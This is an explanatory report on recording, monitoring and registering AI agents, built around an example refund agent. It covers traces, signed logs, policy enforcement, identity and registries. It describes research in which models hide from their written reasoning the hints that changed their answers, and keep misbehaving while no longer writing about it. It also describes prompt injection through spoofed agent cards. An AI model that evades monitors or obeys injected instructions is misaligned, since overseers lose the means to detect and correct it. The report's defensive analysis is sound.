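An execution record stores the steps an agent took on a task, with their inputs, outputs, decisions and costs. Companies use these records to find faults, to trigger action while an agent is still running, and to prove afterwards what happened. For example, if the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer may not receive a complaint until a week later. The retailer then has to work out which accounts the agent opened, what it had read beforehand and why the policy engine allowed the email.

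### Traces and spans

Monitoring software usually stores an execution record as a trace, which is made up of spans. A span describes one operation, such as a model call or a payment. It has a name, a start and end time, an ID of its own and the ID of its parent, which is the operation that led to it. All the spans from one task share a trace ID, so software can put them back together even if several machines recorded them. The trace of a simple refund might look like this:

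```
handle refund request
├─ model call 1
│  └─ read_email
├─ model call 2
│  └─ look_up_order
├─ model call 3
│  └─ issue_refund
│     └─ policy check
├─ model call 4
│  └─ send_email
└─ model call 5 (final answer)
```

The next table gives the details for the refund itself, with invented values. The last column compares them with the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share. These conventions fix each field's name, so a company can change its monitoring product without relabelling everything.

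| Field | Example | In OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | refund-agent, 2.3 | Yes |
| User | User 118, the manager who set the agent to work | No |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |
| Tool | issue_refund | Yes |
| Arguments | Order 5512, $80 | Yes, but off by default |
| Result | Paid, reference 90417 | Yes, but off by default |
| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 14 | No |
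| Tokens | 4,000 read and 60 written, by model call 3 | Yes |
| Cost | 0.86 cents, for model call 3 | No |
| Parent step | Model call 3 | Yes, as for any span |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines those for tools. In the April 2026 versions, all the fields specific to generative AI had the status "Development", which means they could still change. The project has since moved them to a separate repository, as a notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* explains. TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor, wrote that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry advises that software using an older version keep doing so by default, so two agents in the same company may label the same thing differently.

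The missing fields make governance harder. A company can calculate the cost from the tokens if it also keeps the prices that applied that day, but it can't reconstruct a policy decision that way, so others have created fields for it. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for a policy's ID, name, version and decision. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, the open-source project for running software across many machines, records whether a check allowed the action and, separately, whether the check itself worked. It also passes the IDs of the agent and the user along with each request.

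In one of the Kubernetes examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and a gateway refuses. The trace lists the responsible rule as "default-deny" and marks it as implicit, so staff can see that nobody wrote a rule against the deletion and that the gateway refused because no rule allowed it. But the agent's span for the call has the status "OK", while the gateway's has an error. This may only be a slip in the illustration, but real programs can also record conflicting statuses, and anyone who read only the agent's span would think the data had been deleted.

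### Finding faults

Suppose a customer receives the same refund twice. The trace contains two issue_refund spans, and the first ended in a timeout. A developer can see within minutes that the agent retried a payment that had already gone through. Under the Kubernetes proposal, retries keep the same trace ID even if the agent changes the details between attempts, which makes such cases easier to find. Developers can also turn the trace into a test case.

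The records can be incomplete and still serve this use. If the retailer keeps only one trace in ten, a fault that occurs every day will still turn up soon. It also doesn't matter much that the retailer could edit the records, since it has no reason to deceive its own developers.

### Acting on records while the agent runs

Monitoring software often just displays problems on a dashboard, where somebody has to notice them. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe a system that acts on the spans automatically. Both are at Apple. Their system works in four stages:

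1. Each operation produces a signed span. As well as the usual fields, the span has labels for the kind of data involved, how sensitive it is, which jurisdiction it belongs to and which agents it has already passed through.
2. The system checks the signature and looks for replayed or missing spans.
3. A policy engine evaluates 25 policies.
4. An enforcement program lets the operation continue, alerts someone, flags it, redirects it or quarantines the agent by cutting off its tools and network access. Repeated violations lead to stronger responses.

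Giving the system options between permitting and denying an operation seems to help. When Pathak and Jain limited it to those two responses, the share of legitimate operations it wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it had to block borderline cases.

The label for earlier agents helps detect violations that checks on individual transfers would miss. In the paper's example, an order agent passes a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which passes them to an analytics agent in the United States. Checking the first transfer shows no violation because the data hasn't left Europe, and checking the second doesn't show that the data came from there. Only the combined record shows that the data has left the region it was supposed to stay in.

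The researchers tested the system on five agents that handled online orders. In each of ten runs, they inserted 25 violations among 500 operations, for a total of 250 violations. These involved missing consent, biased results, data in the wrong region and unauthorised access. The researchers also gave the same operations to four alternatives to the system.

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
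|---|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboard with no automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Access rules written in Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Checks around each agent, in the style of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Pathak and Jain's system | 98.3% | 0.9% |

Pathak and Jain's comparison favours their own system, because none of the alternatives had a record of which agents the data had passed through. They disclose this and regard that record as part of their contribution. The results therefore support keeping the record, but they don't show that acting on telemetry is better than checking requests at a gateway, because a gateway with the same record might have done as well. When they removed the extra labels from their own system, 12.4% of violations escaped, compared with 10.6% for the gateway, although they may have measured the two on different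 tasks. The gateway was slower, at 340 milliseconds, but a customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice the delay.

Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. Each of the 250 violations is 0.4% of the total, so 27.1%, 89.4% and 98.3% can't be simple proportions of them. It is unclear how a dashboard that took about 15 seconds to detect a violation and couldn't block anything prevented more than a quarter of them.

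The timing is a bigger problem. Pathak and Jain's system took a median of 127 milliseconds to act, and 192 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, measured from the end of the span, which is normally when the operation finishes. Yet they count a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation was complete. The measurement and the definition can be consistent if the span that triggers the response belongs to an earlier step, such as the transfer to the shipping agent, and the system then blocks a later one. That would be a reasonable way to stop data that passes through three agents, but a single bad refund would already have been paid, so the retailer would still need a policy check before the payment.

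Pathak and Jain also ran the system for 48 hours without inserting any violations. They report that it prevented 99.7% of violations, which they consider the more realistic figure. About 37 violations got through, which is 0.3% of the 12,000 traces they collected, so the percentage seems to include traces that contained no violation. If one trace in 20 had contained a violation, as in the main test, the system would have prevented about 94%.

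### A log that reveals tampering

An ordinary log is weak evidence against a customer who disputes a refund, because the retailer could have written the entry after the dispute began. Signing and linking the entries makes such forgery harder.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different text with the same fingerprint. Oswal and Cadeddu use a log of this type for every decision their policy engine makes. To add an entry, the software does the following:

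1. It puts the entry into a standard format, so that the same content always has the same fingerprint.
2. It adds the fingerprint of the previous entry.
3. It calculates the fingerprint of the result.
4. It signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can create one.
5. It appends the entry to the log.

Here are three entries with invented fingerprints, which are much shorter than real ones:

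| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42, refund $80 on order 5512, allowed | None | a91f |
| 2 | 10:43, email the customer on order 5512, allowed | a91f | 7c02 |
| 3 | 10:51, refund $900 on order 5530, refused | 7c02 | e5d8 |

If somebody changes $80 to $8 in entry 1, the fingerprint no longer comes out as a91f. They could replace a91f with the new fingerprint, but entry 2 would still refer to the old one. They also couldn't sign the altered entry without the secret key. If they delete entry 2 instead, entry 3 refers to 7c02, which no longer belongs to any entry. A program that recalculates the fingerprints will detect these changes.

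Checking the fingerprints won't reveal that somebody deleted entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid log by themselves and nothing in them indicates that another entry followed. The newest entries are therefore the easiest to remove, unless somebody else has a record of the latest fingerprint.

The log also doesn't show actions that bypass the policy engine. If the agent finds a way to pay a refund without going through the engine, the engine makes no decision and the software writes no entry. Checking the links between entries won't reveal the omission, because the remaining entries still link together correctly.

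Finally, someone who controls both the database and the signing service can replace the whole log. They can write three new entries with any content, link them and sign them with the real key, and the new log will pass every check. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this weakness in their own system and note that only someone who had kept an earlier copy could detect the change.

### Why an outsider has to check

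If a vendor both runs the log and checks it, customers have to trust the vendor's result. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore publish a separate program that lets their customers export a log and verify it without using the vendor's systems.

This protects the retailer from its vendor, but it does less for a customer who distrusts the retailer. For that dispute, someone independent of both sides should hold an earlier record of the log. The retailer could send just the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, because each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If the retailer later rewrote an old entry, the log would no longer match the auditor's fingerprint. The retailer could still rewrite the current day's entries until it sent that evening's fingerprint.

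Even if entry 1 is genuine, it is evidence only that the policy engine allowed an $80 refund at 10:42, not that the money reached the customer. The retailer would need a record from the payment system or the bank to confirm that.

### Why completeness is harder than authenticity

A program can check whether entries are authentic using only the log and the public key. To check whether the log is complete, it needs information from another source about what the log should contain.

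The refund agent is fairly easy to check because the payment system keeps its own list of refunds, which the retailer can compare with the execution records every night. A payment with no matching entry bypassed the policy engine. The retailer can do the same with the email server's list of messages and the customer database's list of lookups. This check only works for systems that keep such a list, and it works best if different people control the two records, since one person could otherwise alter both.

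When there is nothing to compare a trace with, software can look for sequences that seem to be missing a step. Pathak and Jain trained a statistical model on about 8,000 normal traces, collected over 12 hours. The model learned the usual order of each agent's steps and raised an alert when a sequence was too unlikely. It detected 92.3% of missing spans, compared with 71% for counting the spans. Most of the misses involved retries and other unusual behaviour that hadn't occurred in training. Pathak and Jain set the threshold so that about 5% of the normal training sequences would trigger an alert, so a busy retailer could expect many false alarms.

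An incomplete export is a more ordinary problem. The retailer could hand over only its entries for March, all of them valid, when the disputed refund was in April. Oswal and Cadeddu think an export should state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and that it should be marked incomplete whenever the software can't tell. Their own software originally got this wrong.

They made a worse mistake with the program that verifies the log, which checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported a problem only if it found a bad entry, so it reported none. A company can guard against this by regularly giving its verifier a copy of the log with one entry deliberately altered and confirming that the verifier reports the change.

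### Whether a model's reasoning is a record of why it acted

So far, the retailer's record covers what the agent did but not why. Saving the model's written reasoning may seem to fill that gap.

In 2025, researchers tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted by comparing its answers to questions with and without a hint. In many cases where the hint had changed a model's answer, its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Other experiments showed that when developers penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour, it can learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it.

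The findings are more encouraging for hard tasks. If a model can solve a problem only by working through it in writing, the text tends to contain the steps the answer depends on. Monitoring software that reads the reasoning also tends to catch more misbehaviour than software that sees only the actions. But deciding on an $80 refund is easy for a current model, so the real cause might be missing from the text. Much of this research used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better or worse.

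The retailer may not have the reasoning text, because some providers return only a summary or nothing at all. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because the model would answer from the saved conversation, much as another reader would, and could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

Rerunning the case is a better test. If the retailer suspects that a hidden sentence in the customer's email caused the refund, it can run the case 50 times with the sentence and 50 times without it, in a test system that moves no real money. If the agent pays 45 times with the sentence and twice without it, the sentence very probably caused the refund. This test is possible only if the retailer saved the exact email, instructions, tool descriptions and results, and the provider still offers the same version of the model. The retailer can use the agent's written reasoning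 to choose which sentence to test.

### Volume, delay and personal data

If everything is saved, the records add up quickly. Pathak and Jain estimate that a company with 50 agents can generate more than 10,000 exchanges between agents per hour. They estimate that running their system on Amazon's cloud costs about $180 a month for five agents and $720 for 50, but warn that these figures may be too low.

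Much of the volume is repetition, because every request contains the whole conversation so far. Saving all 50 requests from the earlier task in full would take about 3 megabytes of text, and storing each message only once would reduce that to less than a twentieth.

Companies can also reduce the volume by keeping only a sample of the traces. If the retailer keeps one in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of a disputed refund. It would do better to keep every trace that includes a payment, refusal or error, and to sample only the rest. Problems may not appear until late in a task, so the software has to hold the spans until the task is over and then keep or discard them.

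A signed log also slows the agent down if the agent has to wait for each signature. Each entry needs the fingerprint of the one before, so requests that arrive together have to queue. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest that the software could instead store the decision safely, let the agent proceed and sign the entry shortly afterwards. They regard this as a choice about security as well as speed, because somebody could alter the decision before it is signed without breaking the chain. The retailer could reasonably make the agent wait for the signature on a refund but not on a lookup.

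Personal data is harder to deal with, because the details that make a record useful are often private. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and by default it records no instructions, inputs or outputs. With these settings, the retailer would know that its agent called the refund tool, but not how much it paid or on which order. OpenTelemetry recommends that companies with sensitive data or a large volume of telemetry store the content separately and put only a reference in the trace. Developers could then see how long each step took without being able to read customers' emails.

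When an agent attempts an undefined action, Oswal and Cadeddu's system goes further by saving only the names of the details, such as "recipient", and not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

Separate storage also helps when a customer has the right to have their data deleted. If the customer's address is in entry 1 of a linked log, deleting it breaks the link to entry 2. The retailer can avoid this by storing the address elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the log. But anyone with the fingerprint could still work out the address by calculating the fingerprints of likely addresses and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to the address before calculating the fingerprint, and the retailer should delete that number along with the address.

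### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used in hiring and in assessing people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but if the retailer also used an agent to screen job applicants, three articles of the Act would apply.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it functioned. *Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the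 organisations that use the system. A retailer that built its own hiring agent and used it would be both a provider and a deployer.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a retailer that rents an agent should find out which logs the vendor keeps. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. None of the three articles requires signatures, linked entries or outside verification, so a plain log that the retailer could edit might satisfy the logging duties and still be poor evidence in a dispute.

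None of these duties applies yet. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, expected the rules for high-risk systems to take effect that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and creditworthiness.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.

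Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A retailer that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 might never have to keep these logs if the agent's design doesn't change significantly. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, so whether these agents stay exempt will often depend on whether regulators count that as a significant change.

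## Registries, identity and the search for unlisted agents

To judge whether an agent has changed significantly, a company needs a record of what it was like before, which it can keep in its registry of agents. A registry also helps in emergencies. If the refund agent starts paying the wrong people on a Sunday night, staff can look up who is responsible for it and which systems it can reach.

### What an entry contains

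Here is a possible entry for the refund agent, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent, version 2.3 |
| Owner | User 118, customer service manager (deputy: user 240) |
| Purpose | Handle refund requests that customers send by email |
| Risk class | Medium, because it moves money and reads personal data |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Tools | read_email, look_up_order, issue_refund, send_email |
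| Permissions | Read accounts and orders, refund up to $200 each and $3,000 a day, email only the customer on the order |
| Subagents | photo-checker, version 1.1 |
| Fingerprint of the definition | 4be7 |
| Status | In use since 3 September 2026 |
| Last tested | 30 November 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model or tools change |
| Retirement | When a new version replaces it, or if it has no owner for 14 days |

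Recording the purpose separately from the permissions lets a reviewer compare them. If the agent had permission to change prices, the reviewer could see that its purpose didn't require it. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, so that there is someone to contact. Because people change jobs, the registry should check the staff directory and flag any agent whose owner has left.

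Mistakes in a registry entry matter more when software relies on it. Kaptein and colleagues use an agent's registered details as an input to policies. If someone registers the refund agent as low-risk to avoid paperwork, rules that cover only higher-risk classes won't apply to it.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) gives an example record for an agent that answers questions about employees and payroll. The record lists the agent's model, tools, test scores, last test date, and links to earlier and later versions. It doesn't list permissions or an owner, although the paper's design calls for an owner.

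### From registration to retirement

Companies often test an agent, decide to use it and then record the decision. Kang and Wang instead enter an agent in their registry before anyone has tested it, and the agent's status then depends on the evidence.

| Status | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Draft | Only its developers can use it |
| Approved | It has passed its first tests and can start a limited trial |
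| Published | It has kept passing and a person has signed off, so it serves customers and other agents can find it |
| Deprecated | Its scores have fallen, its tests are out of date or a newer version has replaced it, so its users get a warning |
| Retired | It receives no more work, but its test history remains |

Suppose the retailer wants to give the agent a new model. The new version, 2.4, gets its own draft entry, linked to version 2.3, which keeps serving customers. If version 2.4 passes the tests and scores higher, the retailer publishes it and deprecates version 2.3. The old version stays available for a grace period because other programs may still send it work.

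Marking an agent as retired doesn't stop it from running. Kang and Wang's process also redirects the agent's remaining work and shuts down its software. The retailer should cancel the agent's credentials and permissions too, or someone could restart it later with its old access. The retailer should keep the registry entry, since a customer may dispute a refund months after the agent is shut down.

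Kang, who works at the cloud consultancy DoiT, and Wang tried this on Amazon's cloud with six agents. They present the trial as a check that the design works, not as evidence that it makes agents safer. They had to simulate the later stages. No agent went untested long enough to count as out of date, so they changed the dates to trigger the warning. They described a demotion but did not carry one out.

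Agents needed a correctness score of at least 0.90 to be approved, but the results show one passing with 0.80. Either the table contains an error or the check didn't enforce the threshold.

### Detecting an unapproved change

Someone could change the running agent without updating its entry. The retailer can detect this with the kind of fingerprint that protects a linked log, calculated this time from the agent's definition. The definition consists of the agent's instructions, the name and settings of its model, its tools with their descriptions, and the version of its code. The check works as follows:

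1. When someone approves a version, the retailer's software collects these items in one file.
2. It puts the file into a standard format.
3. It calculates the fingerprint and stores it in the registry.
4. Before each new copy of the agent starts, the software repeats the calculation on what it is about to run.
5. If the fingerprints differ, it refuses to start the agent and alerts the owner.

The standard format is needed because two programs may write the same fields in a different order, which would change the fingerprint. The docs.rs documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library for signing descriptions of agents, explains that such differences would otherwise break the check.

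Suppose a developer shortens the description of the refund tool from "Refund an order after checking that it is eligible" to "Refund an order". The agent might then stop checking eligibility. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that ordinary tools for tracking software components miss this change because it alters neither code nor a package version. The fingerprint would reveal the change, but it would also differ if the developer had only corrected a spelling mistake. The retailer should therefore keep the full definition so that a reviewer can see exactly what changed.

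The agent shouldn't calculate its own fingerprint, because an altered agent could report the old one. Tool descriptions from an outside MCP server can change after the agent has started, so the software should repeat the check whenever it loads them. Long-term memory also influences what the agent does, but it is supposed to change from task to task, so the retailer can't include it in a fixed fingerprint.

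A hosted model is even harder to fingerprint, because it runs on the provider's computers and the retailer has no copy. The definition includes the model's name but not the model itself, so the fingerprint stays at 4be7 even if the provider alters the model or sends requests to a different one under the same name.

If the provider offers a model version that it promises to keep fixed, the retailer can choose that version. It can also record the version that the provider reports with each reply. Both measures rely on what the provider says, so the retailer has to test the agent again to get independent evidence. In Kang and Wang's trial, an agent was considered stale seven days after its last test, and this triggered a new test. If a model changed the day after a weekly test, the agent could serve customers for six days before the next test. A few dozen test cases would probably reveal a large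 change, but not a small rise in errors.

### Public catalogues and registers

"Registry" can also mean a public list, which serves a different purpose from a company's inventory. The MCP Registry is a catalogue of servers that offer tools. An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent to other agents that might send it work. Governments also keep or propose public registers. The table compares what each kind of listing shows.

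| Listing | Who writes it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company inventory | The agent's owner, or the company's software | Someone registered this version and is responsible for it | Which other agents are running |
| MCP Registry | The tool's publisher | The publisher controls the domain or GitHub account in the tool's name | Whether the tool is safe |
| Unsigned Agent Card | Whoever controls the website | This website offers this card | Whether the description is true |
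| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a secret key | Nobody has altered the card since the holder signed it | Whether to trust the holder |
| EU database of high-risk systems | The system's provider | The provider has declared the system | Whether it works as described |

The MCP project launched its registry as a preview in September 2025 and described the entries as self-reported (Model Context Protocol, 2025). To publish under the name com.example, a publisher has to prove that they control example.com. This stops a stranger from using a payment company's domain name, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing under that.

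The MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers that point to where the software is hosted. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to marketplaces that reuse the list. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. In October 2026, the vendor Vaquill searched the registry for "legal" and found 65 servers, none of which had been vetted for the list.

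A company can copy the entries it trusts into a private list, add its own internal tools and let its agents use only what is on that list. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes this arrangement. The retailer needs a private list anyway for its own refund tool, because the public registry doesn't accept servers on private networks.

Agent Cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in 2025 for communication between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. Each agent's card is stored at a fixed location on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required contents, including the agent's name, version, skills and the address where it accepts work; a signature is optional.

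Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived. An attacker could copy the courier's card and change only the address, so that the retailer sends customers' details to the attacker. The attacker could also hide instructions in a skill description, which the refund agent's model will read. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes both attacks and recommends checking signatures. Cards that come from a catalogue or a saved copy need the same check. The toolkit described in AG2's *Card signing* performs it automatically.

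A valid signature only shows that the card is unaltered. Ghumare explains that the retailer must decide separately whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. If the retailer's software fetched the key from an address in the card, an attacker could sign a false card with their own key and pass the check. The retailer should get the courier's key some other way, such as when the two companies sign a contract. A2A has no standard registry of agents to help with this.

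Several projects propose registries for agents. *AgentHub* (2025) describes the Agent Name Service, which would work like the directory that turns website names into addresses, and the NANDA Index, a decentralised list whose entries lead to signed statements about what an agent can do and is permitted to do. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains that NANDA keeps each entry to 120 bytes or less and stores changeable details elsewhere, so that the list can cope with agents that come and go quickly. The reliability of a signed statement still depends on who signed it. If a courier vouches for its own agent, a retailer learns only what the courier wants to tell it.

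In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government had no unified system for identifying them across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The EU's AI Act provides for a database in which providers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III before selling them or putting them into use. A hiring agent would probably have to be registered. The database covers systems, not each running copy, so a website couldn't use it to find out whose agent was visiting.

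### What developers disclose

A retailer that buys an agent needs the developer's help to complete its own registry entry for it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much developers make public about their agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, as of the end of 2025. They relied on public sources and developers' corrections, and didn't test the agents.

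Of the 1,350 fields, 227 had no information. Gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. In these eight fields, 66% of entries were empty for company agents, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

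A developer may have done testing even if the field is empty. Business customers can often get documents that the public can't, which may partly explain why developers of products for companies seem so secretive. But developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The data are also a year old, and the index leaves out agents that companies build for their own use.

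Almost all of the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a fault in one of these models may cause several agents from different vendors to go wrong on the same day. If a company's registry has a field for each agent's model, the company can search for all the agents that use the faulty one.

### Proving which agent is acting

A registry entry for the refund agent is little help if the payment system can't identify the agent's requests. If the agent uses a clerk's login, the records show only the clerk. She could be blamed for the agent's mistakes, or she could refund her own purchases and blame the agent. The agent also has all the clerk's permissions, and the retailer can't cancel its access without locking her out.

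Typing a password into the agent's conversation is also risky, because the password then goes to the model provider with every later request. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* notes that the MCP specification warns against collecting sensitive information through the protocol's feature for asking users questions.

Oswal and Cadeddu instead give each agent a credential that lasts only minutes. They build on SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying running software. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

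1. The retailer's computing platform starts a copy of the agent, with a small helper program beside it.
2. The helper asks an identity service for a credential.
3. The service checks facts that the agent can't choose for itself, such as which program is running, where it is running and under which service account.
4. The service issues the credential, and the helper renews it before it expires.
5. The agent uses the credential to open a connection to the policy engine, which relies on the identity that the connection proves and ignores any name in the message.

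The last step prevents an agent from posing as another agent that has more permissions. Nobody has to approve each copy by hand, and a stolen credential works only briefly.

Waiting for a credential to expire is a slow way to stop an agent. If the credential lasts five minutes, an agent that makes four calls a second, like the ledger agent, could make 1,200 more calls before losing access. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore check an emergency stop on every request. Every agent also needs a helper program, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The method works best on computers the company manages, because an agent on an employee's laptop may have no platform to confirm its identity.

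### Acting for someone else

Many agents act for a particular person, and their credentials should identify both the agent and that person. Suppose a clerk called Dana asks the refund agent to deal with a broken lamp. The refund agent passes the photographs to the photo-checker, which needs to open the order. The retailer could authorize this access in several ways.

| What the photo-checker presents | What the order system records | Drawback |
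|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana | Both agents vanish from the record |
| The refund agent's credential | The refund agent | The photo-checker can also issue refunds |
| Its own credential | The photo-checker | Nobody knows whose work it was doing |
| A new token for this task | The photo-checker, for Dana, through the refund agent, reading order 5512 only | Every system has to support such tokens |

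The best record is a new token that identifies both Dana and the refund agent. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, has an extension called token exchange that can produce one. The agent presents proof of Dana's authority along with its own, and the identity service returns the token. The token should grant only the permissions that Dana and the agent share. If Dana may refund up to $100 and the agent up to $200, the agent should be able to refund only up to $100 when it works for her.

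When the refund agent delegates to the photo-checker, the next token can list both agents. But under the token exchange standard, systems must ignore earlier agents in the list when they decide whether to allow a request. The list can help an investigator afterwards, but it can't by itself stop a request that passed through an agent the retailer distrusts. To block such requests, the retailer would need a policy engine that tracks the earlier steps.

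According to WorkOS, which sells identity software, NIST treats long chains of agents, in which one agent starts a second that calls a third, as an open problem. The problem is worse if the third agent belongs to the courier, because the two companies may not share an identity service.

Sometimes it isn't obvious whom an agent acts for. When a customer's email starts the refund agent, no employee has made a request. The token shouldn't name the customer as the person the agent acts for, since the email could come from an attacker. It could instead name user 118, the manager who set the agent to work, as long as everyone understands that the manager didn't approve each refund.

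Passing a person's name along the chain also reveals it to every system in the chain. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. Sharing Dana's name within the retailer does little harm. The courier could instead receive a reference number that only the retailer can trace back to her.

Standards bodies are working on these questions. Flanagan reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and that one session dealt with tracing delegation. She observes that many of these problems are old and unresolved, and that agents make them more urgent.

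In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked how companies might identify agents and what information about an agent is essential. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that it received more than 600 formal responses. The project is considering existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, but doesn't currently cover outside agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains. It therefore might not cover the courier's agent.

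NIST has since started a series of blog posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. Captain Compliance's summary of that post highlights its advice to check existing identity systems against current standards before adding more agents. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. Companies don't have to follow this guidance.

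### Finding unlisted agents

The retailer also needs to look for agents that nobody registered. It can search its code for programs that call a model in a loop, list the software running on its computers, review the credentials it has issued and examine network traffic to model providers. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that reconciling these sources is harder than finding possible agents, and that the most useful output is a list of where the sources disagree.

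The table shows how that might look for five invented cases.

| In company code | Running on company computers | Holds a credential | Contacts a model provider | Registry status | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use | The refund agent, working normally |
| Yes | No | No | No | None | An abandoned experiment, which can wait |
| No | No | An employee's login | Yes | None | An agent on a laptop in marketing |
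| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Software from an unknown source, which needs urgent attention |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Retired | A credential that someone forgot to cancel |

Each source misses some agents. Traffic alone also produces many false alarms, because an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser contacts a model provider too. An agent whose model runs on the same computer sends no such traffic. An agent built into rented software, such as a customer database, runs on the vendor's computers and may appear in none of these sources. The retailer might find it only in the vendor's settings or on an invoice.

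The agents' own labels are of limited help in identifying them. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website check that they came from it.

The overlap between two sources can give a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from both, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the retailer finds 40 agents through their credentials and 30 through network traffic, with 20 appearing in both. The credentials revealed two thirds of the agents found in the traffic, so they probably reveal about two thirds of all agents, which makes the total about 60. The retailer has found 50, so about 10 are missing. The real number is probably higher,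 because the method assumes the sources are independent, and an agent missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other.

### Whether a registry covers only those who comply

People who register their agents would probably have been careful anyway. Oswal and Cadeddu write that controls on known agents alone cover "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". The retailer could have a perfect registry entry for the refund agent and know nothing about the agent in marketing.

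One way to deal with unlisted agents is to make registration a condition of access. The identity service issues credentials only to registered agents, and the payment system refuses callers without them, so an unregistered agent can run but can't pay anyone. A gateway can restrict access to models and tools in the same way. This works well for systems that only software uses. A customer database is harder to protect because staff also have to log in, and an agent can use an employee's login. Stronger login checks, such as a physical security key, don't fully solve this, because an agent that operates a web browser can start work after the employee has logged in.

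The retailer can make borrowed logins less tempting by making registration easy. If approval takes three weeks, the person in marketing will use their own login in the meantime. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* describes how agents built with two of Microsoft's tools appear in the company's identity directory automatically. This includes agents that people forget to register, but misses those built with other tools. A person still needs to add the purpose and risk class to each automatic entry.

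Another approach is to learn from refusals. When Oswal and Cadeddu's policy engine refuses an undefined action, the system records it so that staff can define the action and write a rule for it. The system keeps one row for each type of action rather than one for each attempt, because a refused agent may try again thousands of times and fill the table. The action is still refused if the recording fails.

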